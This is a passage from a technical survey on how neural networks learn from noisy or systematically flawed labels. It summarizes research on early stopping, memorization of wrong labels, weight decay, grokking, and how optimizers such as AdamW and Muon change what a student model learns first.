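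Take Δ = 0.4 and 100 examples, of which 80 have correct labels and 20 have wrong ones. A correct example pushes the weights towards v, and a wrong one pushes them away. If we ignore the noise for a moment, the total push depends only on the probability that the student gives to the true class:

| Probability of the true class | Push from 80 correct labels | Push from 20 wrong labels | Net push towards v |
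|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 | −10 |

At the start, the student gives each class a probability of about one half, so all residuals have the same size and the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of the update. The student moves towards v and begins to predict the true class even for mislabeled examples. This shrinks the residuals of the correctly labeled examples and enlarges those of the mislabeled ones. When the probability of the true class reaches 0.8, the two groups' gradients cancel along v, but each mislabeled example now contributes four times as much as each correctly labeled one.

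The mislabeled examples can still change the weights through the noise in their inputs, which differs between examples. With enough dimensions, the student can fit each example's label using that example's own noise, as the minimum-norm grader did with the word counts of individual essays.

Liu and colleagues prove that this happens when n and p grow together, with p/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. For Δ = 0.4 and 1,000 examples, p would be between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. If σ is small enough, then with high probability there is a period of at least on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, during which every step has a correlation of at least 1/6 with the direction v. A random direction in that many dimensions would have almost no correlation with v. By the end of this period, the student's accuracy on the mislabeled training examples, measured against the true labels, has risen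 from about 50% to more than 99.99%. If training then continues forever, the student fits every wrong label.

The theorem applies even without a deep network, so depth isn't what produces the two phases. But it assumes that the groups lie far apart. The proof's accuracy bound can reach 99.99% only if σ is below about 0.005, which puts the two centers more than 350 standard deviations apart along v. In practice, looser conditions seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues saw both phases in a simulation with 50 examples, 100 dimensions, σ = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped.

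For flawed supervision, it matters more that the coin flips don't depend on where an input lies within its group. The inputs have a variance of about 1 along v and σ² in every other direction, so v is the one direction the student learns quickly. The intent lies along v, while the errors are spread over all directions. If the supervisor's mistakes instead followed a second high-variance direction, the student would learn them in the first phase too, as in the earlier linear examples.

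Liu and colleagues tested their account by changing the residuals. They kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and added a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it. The term keeps correctly labeled images contributing to the gradient and cancels the contribution of mislabeled ones. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% random labels, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% random labels. When they instead used a more standard penalty for departing from the running average, the network overfitted its early predictions and still eventually memorized the wrong labels.

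The method protects whatever the network learned first. If that includes a systematic error, the running average contains the error too.

### A guarantee for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Their inputs have length 1 and form K clusters, and every input is within a small distance ε of its cluster's center. All inputs in a cluster have the same intended label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels for different classes are at least δ apart. The supervisor gives the wrong label to at most a fraction ρ of the examples in each cluster.

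The main condition is

ρ ≤ δ/8.

The clusters must also be tight enough, and the network must have enough hidden units for the number of clusters. Gradient descent on the squared error then needs a number of steps proportional to

‖C‖²/λ.

C is the matrix of cluster centers, and ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The eigenvalue λ measures how well the network can tell the centers apart, and it shrinks if two of them are close together. After that many steps, with high probability, the network's output is closest to the intended label for every input in every cluster, including all the mislabeled training examples. The stopping time is at most of order K/λ and doesn't grow with the number of examples.

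Some arithmetic makes the limit of δ/8 plausible. A network that treats all inputs in a cluster alike can at best predict the cluster's average label. A wrong label differs from the intended one by at most 2, so if a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, the average shifts by at most 2ρ, which is δ/4 at the limit. The intended label remains the closest one as long as the prediction shifts by less than δ/2, which leaves some room for the network's other errors.

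With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem holds with up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit drops to about 2.8%. Networks tolerate far more wrong labels in experiments. When Li and colleagues gave half of the MNIST training images random labels and stopped training early, the network still predicted the correct labels of nearly all of them.

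To fit a wrong label, the network has to give different outputs to two nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that its weights must then move a distance of at least order δ/ε from initialization. When clusters are very tight, the weights only need to move a distance of order √(K/λ) to learn the clusters' intended labels. In kernel terms, differences between clusters lie along a few fast directions, while differences within clusters lie along slow ones.

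Real image data have some of this structure. Li and colleagues took 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles and calculated how each output of a network with about 270,000 weights responds to small changes in the weights. Only 10 to 20 directions produced a response more than a tenth as strong as the strongest. The distribution of strengths looked similar before and after training.

The theorem allows the mistakes to depend on the input in any way, provided that they stay a small minority within every cluster. A grader may misjudge a few essays of each kind for predictable reasons, and the early-stopped network will still learn the intended grades.

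The theorem doesn't cover a grader who misjudges *all* essays of one kind, because the network would learn those wrong grades as fast as the correct grades of the other clusters. Its assumptions also exclude similar inputs with different intended labels, such as two proofs that differ in one decisive line. To grade both proofs correctly, the network would have to move its weights as far as it does to memorize a mistake, so early stopping that prevents memorization would also prevent it from learning the correct grades. The proof also requires the output weights to stay fixed during training and the activation to be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks.

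### How many random mistakes a network tolerates

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how unreliable labels can be before a network trained on them fails. They trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 MNIST digits, changing each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They changed the labels only once, before training, so the network couldn't average out the mistakes by seeing the same image with several labels. Its error on new digits was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% with half the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% wrong.

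A network can still learn to classify digits from labels that are wrong 80% of the time if the errors are spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits. An image of a seven is then labeled "7" with probability 20% and each other digit with probability of about 8.9%, so the correct label is more than twice as common as any other.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correct labels and added random ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network still classified 91% of new MNIST digits correctly. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so the correct digit made up 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%. On CIFAR-10, a deep network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

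As with Wu and Sahai's nearly random labels, a network needs more data when the correct label has only a small lead over the wrong ones. With 10 random labels for every correct one, the MNIST network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. The architecture also mattered. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network without hidden layers reached only about 40% accuracy.

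In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and gradually shifted the noise towards one favored wrong class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the favored wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. It made little difference whether the favored class looked like the true one.

Neither group tracked the order of learning, but the limits they found fit the gradient account, in which a network learns the most common label within a group of similar inputs. Both groups also used label errors that depended at most on the class, never on the individual image. Suppose a tenth of all sevens have a crossbar, and a supervisor labels every one of those as a one. Only about 1% of all digits are then mislabeled, far less than the 80% in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. But the wrong label is the most common one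 among sevens with crossbars, so a student that can detect crossbars will learn the mistake. Human annotators may well make errors of this kind.

### A ReLU network taught by a linear one

When the supervisor is a trained model, its mistakes depend on the input, and a student may have to learn from inputs on which the supervisor does no better than chance. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a linear network that supervises a two-layer ReLU network on a task with two classes. Each input consists of three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class, while a hard signal is a class-specific vector ν that may appear as either ν or −ν.

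A linear model can't use the hard signal, because −ν subtracts whatever ν adds to its score. But a ReLU network can use one unit to detect ν and another to detect −ν.

Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some one of each. The linear supervisor trains on correct labels and learns the easy signals, so it correctly labels almost every input that contains one. On inputs with only hard signals, its answer depends mostly on the noise patch and is right half the time. In a simulation where 30% of inputs had only hard signals, its accuracy was 85.1%, close to the 85% expected from guessing on those inputs and labeling the rest correctly.

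The student can learn the hard signal from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal, because the easy signal led the supervisor to the correct label. Of every 100 inputs in the simulation, 30 contained both signals. In total, 60 contained a hard signal, and about 45 of those had a correct label.

What the student makes of this majority depends on the amount of data. With few labels, it fits them mainly by memorizing the noise patches, and it can train until it has fitted every label. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on the size of

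n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d),

where n is the number of labels, p the share of inputs with both signals, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension of a patch. If this quantity is above a certain constant, the student far outperforms its supervisor even though it has fitted all the wrong labels. If it is below another constant, the student's error is at least 12% of the share of inputs with only hard signals. In the simulation the quantity is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student with 75 labels did about as well as its supervisor, and the student with 2,000 did better.

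With many labels, the signals recur so often that the student learns them before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that in this case, at some point early in training, the student predicts the *true* label of every training input, including those the supervisor mislabeled, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. In the simulation with 20,000 labels, the student reached nearly perfect test accuracy while the number of training labels it matched was still only about the number that were correct.

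As training continued, the student's accuracy fell, and in their experiments it often ended near or below the supervisor's. Oh and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the residuals, though they haven't proved that this decline must happen. Once the student has fitted the inputs with both signals, those inputs barely change the weights, so the remaining updates come mainly from inputs with only hard signals. About half of these have wrong labels, and those have the larger residuals, so the updates tend to make the student unlearn the hard signal.

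More data therefore changes when the student should stop training. With 2,000 labels it could safely fit them all, but with 20,000 it needed to stop early.

A test on altered MNIST images gave weaker support. Oh and colleagues reduced the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, surrounded all digits with noise and asked whether pairs of digits were even or odd. With 500 labels, the fully trained student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's advantage rose and then fell as expected, but the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was between 1.2 and 4 points, so the trend could partly be chance.

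### From image classifiers to language models

The experiments on images mostly started from random weights, but language models usually learn a new task by fine-tuning, which starts from weights shaped by earlier training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) showed on images that earlier training can affect how fast a network memorizes a wrong label. A network that had learned CIFAR-10 from correct labels took 99 steps to fit the wrong label when it was trained further on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The same kind of network, first trained with 50% label noise, took 2 steps.

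The two phases also appear when BERT, an early language model, is fine-tuned. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels to recognize names in text and identified three phases, which they called fitting, settling and memorization. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, after corrupting 40% of the labels, with some wrong classes favored over others. Examples with correct labels had a lower loss than those with wrong ones, and the difference narrowed during training, as we would expect if the model fits the correct labels first and the wrong ones later.

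The method of fine-tuning can also limit memorization. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that methods that train only a small number of added weights, such as LoRA, were generally more robust than ordinary fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong. They attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorize.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) shows this order of learning most clearly, in small language models trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training it had memorized almost all of them and still solved new sums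 almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then examined what the final model computed when it reproduced a memorized answer. They decoded the first digit of the answer from each of the model's layers. At the third of its four layers, the decoded digit was the correct one for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized one for about 10%. At the last layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one for almost all of them. The model had kept its general method of addition and learned to override it for particular sums. This may be why the wrong labels did so little harm to its accuracy on new sums.

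A model can also memorize before it learns the rule. Du and colleagues point to grokking, in which a network fits its training set but begins to generalize only much later. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a more direct exception. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113, and replaced a share of the answers with random ones. Each training step used the whole training set. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the correct ones. The same happened with four different optimizers and with a three-layer network on MNIST.

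Liu and Lu suggest that when every step uses all the data, a wrong label can have a larger effect on the weights than a correct one. That can't be the whole reason, because Liu and colleagues prove the opposite order for training that also uses all the data at every step. In modular addition, the lack of an easy shared pattern probably contributes. Adding 1 to either number changes the answer, so before the network has found the rule, a correct answer looks as arbitrary as a wrong one. But this doesn't explain the result on MNIST, where images of the same digit resemble each other.

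Even these networks had learned the rule as well as memorizing the mistakes. Liu and Lu knew that networks solve modular addition with periodic waves, so they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the original network did poorly on new sums, while the filtered one was almost always right. Another method they tried, which assumes nothing about the form of the rule, also improved accuracy on new sums, but by less.

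## Weight decay and the cost of exceptions in neural networks

A network that has learned how to add can answer a new sum without any extra weights. To reproduce a wrong answer from its training set, it needs extra weights, because the general method doesn't produce that answer. Weight decay keeps shrinking those weights, so the exception lasts only if the gradient from the mislabeled example is large enough to offset the decay. Strong weight decay can therefore remove exceptions while leaving the rule in place. Ordinary weight decay may be too weak, though, since a small Inception network trained with it still fitted completely random labels.

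### What a rule costs and what an exception costs

An example with made-up numbers shows which exceptions survive. Suppose a network grades essays by summing the outputs of hidden units, each of which responds to one group of k essays. A unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b adds s = ab to the grade of every essay in its group. Fitting the labels exactly requires s = 1. We minimize half the squared error, summed over the essays, plus a penalty of ½μ(a² + b²) for each unit, and we ignore overlaps between groups.

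The cheapest way to reach a given s is to make the two weights equal, so that a² + b² = 2s. Training then minimizes

½k(1 − s)² + μs

for each unit. The solution is s = 1 − μ/k if k is larger than μ, and s = 0 otherwise. For μ = 20:

| What the unit adds to the grade | Essays in the group, k | Strength learned, s |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for sound argument (the intent) | 500 | 0.96 |
| Extra credit for length (a systematic error) | 100 | 0.80 |
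| A correction for one mistyped grade (a random error) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 100 grades are mistyped, each a point too high. These errors affect as many labels as the bias toward length and add as much squared error. But fitting them all requires 100 units with a total squared weight of 200, while one unit with a squared weight of 2 can express the whole bias. The intent also requires a squared weight of 2. The penalty therefore keeps the network from learning any of the typing errors but leaves four-fifths of the bias.

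The sharp cutoff comes from multiplying two weights. A linear student with a single weight per group would instead learn the fraction k/(k + μ), as in ridge regression, and this fraction is small for an exception but never zero.

Real networks have to build each rule out of many weights because they have no ready-made unit for it. Doing so is worthwhile only if the rule covers enough examples.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

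In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used a similar comparison of weight norms to explain grokking, or delayed generalization. Their "circuits" are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits, the network's scores for the possible answers. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm.

With weight decay, the training objective is cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Once a circuit gives the right answers, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy further, so the cross-entropy term pushes the circuit's weights up while the penalty pushes them down. The balance favors the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits for the same weight norm. In grokking, a memorizing circuit forms quickly and a generalizing one forms slowly. If the generalizing circuit is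 more efficient, training can lower the total loss even after the model has memorized the training data, by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, and test accuracy rises.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. The test loss never fell when they made the generalizing table less efficient. When they let both tables grow equally fast, it fell immediately, without the delay typical of grokking.

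The generalizing circuit should become more efficient as the dataset grows, because a new example that the rule already answers correctly adds nothing to the rule's weight penalty, while a memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example. Memorizing should therefore incur the smaller penalty with a handful of examples, and the rule should incur the smaller penalty above some critical dataset size. The theory predicts that this size doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, provided there is some, because stronger decay increases both penalties by the same factor.

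Varma and colleagues tested these predictions by training one-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, on addition modulo 113. The norm required for a given logit rose with the number of examples in networks that memorized random answers, but stayed the same in networks that had learned the rule.

They then took networks that had learned the rule from all the sums and continued training them on a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. The drop occurred at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. This is strong evidence for the theory, since it's hard to see why a network would otherwise unlearn a rule that still fits all its training data.

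Near the critical size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for a long time before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that some of the six would also have generalized fully with more training.

This explanation is incomplete. Efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may play the same role in those cases, but they didn't test this. They also consider only the weight norm, while circuits may compete for other resources. In modular addition, a network can either learn one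 rule or memorize a table of answers. A language model combines many circuits with different efficiencies, so we shouldn't expect one critical size for everything it learns.

### Sums with wrong answers

A network can fit a correctly labeled training set with the rule alone, but if some labels are wrong, it must either store them as exceptions or accept some training error. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) studied this tradeoff in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 possible sums. They trained the networks on 10% to 90% of the sums and replaced up to 90% of the training answers with random ones.

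With half of the sums and 35% random answers, the outcome depended on the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Outcome | Accuracy on new sums | Wrong training answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Near 100% | Nearly all |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Near 100% | Some |
| 15 | Full inversion | Near 100% | Almost none |
| 20 | Forgetting | About chance | Almost none |

"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In full inversion, the network gives the true answers even to the mislabeled sums, so it matches only about 65% of its training labels. Doshi and colleagues also found a memorization phase, in which a network fits all its training labels but does no better than chance on new sums. This happened when the training set was small or most of its labels were wrong.

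In the coexistence phase, different hidden units handled the rule and the exceptions. Some units had the periodic weights that networks use for modular addition, and others had no clear period. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least periodic units first, accuracy on the mislabeled sums fell while accuracy on new sums stayed high. Removing the most periodic units first had the opposite effect. With stronger weight decay, periodic units replaced nearly all the others.

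The regularized networks stopped fitting the exceptions late in training. They first fitted their training labels and learned the rule, and then their training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about the share of correct labels. Stopping training between these two stages would have preserved the mistakes.

At a decay of 20, the network also reached perfect test accuracy, but its weights then kept shrinking until it lost the rule as well. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with adaptive optimizers and with activations such as squaring, which make the output nearly zero when the weights are small.

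To extend the earlier illustration to these phases, suppose the rule requires 300 units of squared weight and each separately stored answer requires 0.2. Half of the sums is about 4,704 examples, and 35% of that half is about 1,646.

| What the network stores | Squared weight | Wrong labels left unfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer separately | 941 | 0 |
| The rule and the exceptions | 629 | 0 |
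| The rule alone | 300 | 1,646 |

With these penalties, the rule plus exceptions has a lower total penalty than a full table whenever more than 1,500 labels are correct. That fits the finding that networks tolerate more corruption when they have more data. Stronger decay raises both totals in proportion, so it can't change which is lower. But it does increase how much dropping the exceptions reduces the penalty, which fits the change from coexistence to full inversion.

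The experiments differ from this account in one respect. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger decay also let networks learn the rule from a smaller share of the sums, whereas Varma and colleagues found no effect of decay strength on the critical size. The difference may come from training time. Doshi and colleagues trained these networks for only 2,000 steps, while Varma and colleagues measured where training converged. Grokking takes far longer with less data and with weaker decay, so some of the networks that Doshi and colleagues classified as memorizing might have learned the rule later. The two groups also used different loss functions.

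The main effect of weight decay appears in more than one architecture. Doshi and colleagues found full inversion in small transformers and in a four-layer network trained on MNIST digits. With cross-entropy loss on modular addition, however, full inversion appeared only in a narrow range of decay strengths, and stronger decay stopped the network from learning either the rule or the exceptions.

All the wrong answers in these experiments were random. Suppose a supervisor instead added 1 to every sum whose first number was even. About half the labels would be wrong, but one extra rule would account for all the errors. Weight decay strong enough to remove thousands of random exceptions would probably leave that rule in place.

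### How AdamW shrinks weights

Both groups trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It builds on Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. As Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) write it out in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, an AdamW step changes each weight θ by

−γ m/(√v + ε) − γλθ.

Here γ is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The quantities m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, with a correction for the start of training.

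An L2 penalty instead adds the squared weights to the loss. Its gradient, λθ, becomes part of m and v, so Adam rescales the shrinkage along with the rest of the gradient. If two weights have the same value but typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and the penalty is small compared with these gradients, Adam shrinks the second weight about 100 times as fast as the first. AdamW shrinks both by the same fraction.

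*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, proves that weight decay and L2 regularization differ for adaptive optimizers. If the numbers Adam divides each weight's updates by stayed fixed, AdamW would be equivalent to an L2 penalty that is heavier on weights with large gradients. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two methods also differ for SGD with momentum.

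The theory of circuit efficiency adds an L2 penalty to the loss. This only approximates the experiments, which use AdamW, because AdamW does not exactly minimize the total squared weight.

The formula also helps to compare decay strengths. Adam's rescaled gradient is usually at most about 1, so even if the gradient always points the same way, a weight stops growing at about 1/λ. This limit is about 0.07 for λ = 15, which gave full inversion. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. At that setting the limit is about 10, which leaves much more room for exceptions.

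### What weight decay does in ordinary training

In ordinary training, weight decay may help for reasons unrelated to the cost of exceptions. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on subsets of a large image collection. When the networks made many passes over a small subset, weight decay improved their accuracy on new images even though they still reached zero training error.

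D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise in SGD, meaning the random differences between its steps and full-gradient steps. This noise is roughly proportional to the examples' remaining errors. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing, so the cross-entropy approaches zero and the noise disappears. Weight decay limits the growth, which keeps the loss above zero and the noise present. They conjecture that, on average, the noise then acts like an extra penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights.

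In one comparison, runs with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates reached the same training loss and weight norm after the learning rate was lowered. Their test errors still differed, and the best results required a large initial learning rate, so a small norm can't explain the whole benefit. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, performance depended mainly on the product of learning rate and decay strength, and was best when that product was about 0.005.

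Large language models often see most of their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on text seen only once and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss. It kept the weights smaller, so each step changed their direction more, as a higher learning rate would. When they trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate to produce the same relative changes, they reproduced the entire loss curve. An ordinary L2 penalty gave a similar improvement, so AdamW's form of decay wasn't essential.

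Weight decay also prevented numerical failures. At a learning rate of 0.001 in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, training broke down for all three random seeds without decay but remained stable with it.

These benefits depend on the training setup. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help models with a billion weights when they were trained for a single pass over 96 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that the models converged faster without it.

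In the addition experiments, weight decay removed wrong answers that the network had already memorized, so D'Angelo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it is never useful as an explicit regularizer in modern deep learning. But they used standard data sets without added label errors, and their explanation may well be right for those. If ordinary weight decay improves a model, that is therefore not evidence that it has filtered out a supervisor's mistakes.

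### Repetition and forgetting in language models

When language models see the same text many times, much stronger weight decay than usual helps. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and tuned the decay for each model size. The best value was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. Every increase in size improved performance with tuned decay, whereas with the usual decay of 0.1 the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million weights. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that strong decay helps substantially with only 100 million distinct tokens.

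Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how much damage repetition does. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion weights, and in their simplest formula repetition raises the validation loss by

P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights and U the number of distinct tokens. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. In a single pass, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. Like early stopping, it also suppresses useful patterns, so it helps only when there is enough overfitting to prevent.

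Han and colleagues measured overfitting more directly, as the difference between validation loss and training loss. In a model with a billion weights, this gap shrank steadily as they increased the decay. Stronger decay also tended to improve results after fine-tuning on other tasks. After a long training run, a model with a decay of 0.3 had a slightly worse validation loss than one with 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609) but performed better after fine-tuning. Choosing the decay by validation loss alone can therefore produce a worse starting point for a student.

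To study how models forget particular examples, Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training text, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on other text. Stronger weight decay made the model forget the questions faster. A likely explanation is that decay in AdamW multiplies the remaining contribution of every earlier update by 1 − γλ at each step, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, half of a contribution is gone after about 23,000 steps, and with λ = 1 after about 2,300.

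The models forgot even faster than this calculation implies, and they forgot somewhat without any weight decay, because later updates also overwrite earlier ones. Forgetting also depended on new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model never completely lost its advantage on the inserted questions.

Weight decay may do less to limit memorization in larger models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how weight decay and other training examples affect how well Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, recite passages from their training text. For passages that appeared more than five times, both worked against recitation, mostly in the lower layers. The effect weakened as the models grew, and in the largest ones decay slightly helped recitation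 on average. The estimates leave out Adam's momentum, so this small reversal is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a fixed amount of decay limits memorization in models of any size.

None of these language-model measurements used a flawed supervisor's labels, and when strong models did learn from weaker models' labels, more weight decay didn't help. Repeated text and benchmark questions are like random errors because each needs its own exception. A grader's preference for long essays is instead a systematic error, and new examples of it appear throughout training. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, models overfitted most to questions that recurred at intervals throughout training, more than to those concentrated near the end. Systematic errors also recur, so new updates can restore what weight decay removes.

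## How the choice of optimizer and gradient noise change what is learned

Gradient descent changes the weights most where the gradient is largest. This is why, in many of the earlier cases, students learned an intent shared by many examples before they memorized scattered mistakes. Adam and a newer optimizer called Muon even out the differences between large and small gradients, which speeds up training but also changes the order in which a student learns. Random noise in the gradients can change that order too.

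### One component at a time

Suppose a supervisor gives each essay several grades, such as argument, style and accuracy. A linear student needs a matrix of weights with one row per grade. We can split any matrix into components, each of which responds to one direction of the input and adds one fixed pattern to the grades. The strength of a component is its singular value.

A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together. It can still represent only linear functions, but it learns them in a different order. Take two layers that start with tiny weights, and inputs that vary equally in all directions. A one-layer student would learn the same fraction of every component at any given time, so stopping early couldn't separate them. With two layers, a component that has strength s in the labels and strength σ in the student grows at the rate

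dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

The equation comes from 2014 work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. A tiny component therefore grows exponentially at rate 2s, and the strong components become large first.

For example, suppose the labels contain one component of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and both start at 0.001 in the student. At t = 2 the student has learned almost all of the strong component and 5% of the weak one. Training then seems to stall because the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though the loss could still fall.

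In the one-layer models, only the inputs determined what the student learned first. Here the order also depends on how strong each component is in the labels, whether it comes from the intent or from the supervisor's mistakes.

### Muon's equal steps

Muon splits the gradient of a whole weight matrix into components, sets all their singular values to 1, and steps in the resulting direction. If two components have singular values of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent changes the first 100 times as much as the second, while Muon changes both equally. In practice, Muon adds momentum and uses a fast approximation to the split. Developers have used it to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

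*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of Muon with an exact split and no momentum. In the two-layer network, every component grows as t² until it reaches its strength in the labels, so the weak components finish growing first.

| Optimizer | Training time t | Share learned of the component with strength 4 | Share learned of the component with strength 1 |
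|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 43% | 1% |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 100% | 5% |
| Gradient descent | 5 | 100% | 96% |
| Simplified Muon | 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| Simplified Muon | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Simplified Muon | 2 | 100% | 100% |

(The two optimizers take steps of different sizes, so their times aren't comparable.)

If the strong component is the intent and the weak one is the supervisor's mistake, the supervisor's squared error is 1. A student trained with gradient descent and stopped at t = 2 has a squared error of 0.003. The Muon student's error never falls below 1, because it has learned the whole mistake by the time it has learned a quarter of the intent.

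If the weak component is the intended one, the supervisor's squared error is 16. The gradient descent student's error is lowest before any training, at about 1. The Muon student's error falls to 0.5 at about t = 0.7, because it has then learned only half a unit of each component. Early stopping therefore favors the strong components of the labels under gradient descent. With Muon, it limits all components to the same size, which helps when the mistake is the larger component.

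### What students miss when they learn everything at once

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same difference in a nonlinear network. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by the handwriting or by the pixel. They then tested networks trained with SGD and Muon on images where the pixel and the handwriting indicated different digits. The SGD network relied on the handwriting for much longer and still mostly followed it at the end of training, even in a run ten times as long. The Muon network ended up following the pixel more often.

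This result depended on how bright the pixel was. When the pixel was faint, the handwriting was the stronger feature and SGD did better, but when it was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Earlier papers reported that SGD's preference for simple features made it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain a misleading shortcut, but this experiment shows that the preference can also help.

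Their second task had seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into the same target pattern whatever the source. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers for the other 35 pairings, while the simplified Muon network had memorized each training pairing separately.

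Gradient descent learns a shared solution faster than one that works for only one pairing, because every pairing contributes to the shared solution's gradient. Networks often fit correct labels before random wrong ones for a similar reason. Muon's rescaling removes the shared solution's speed advantage.

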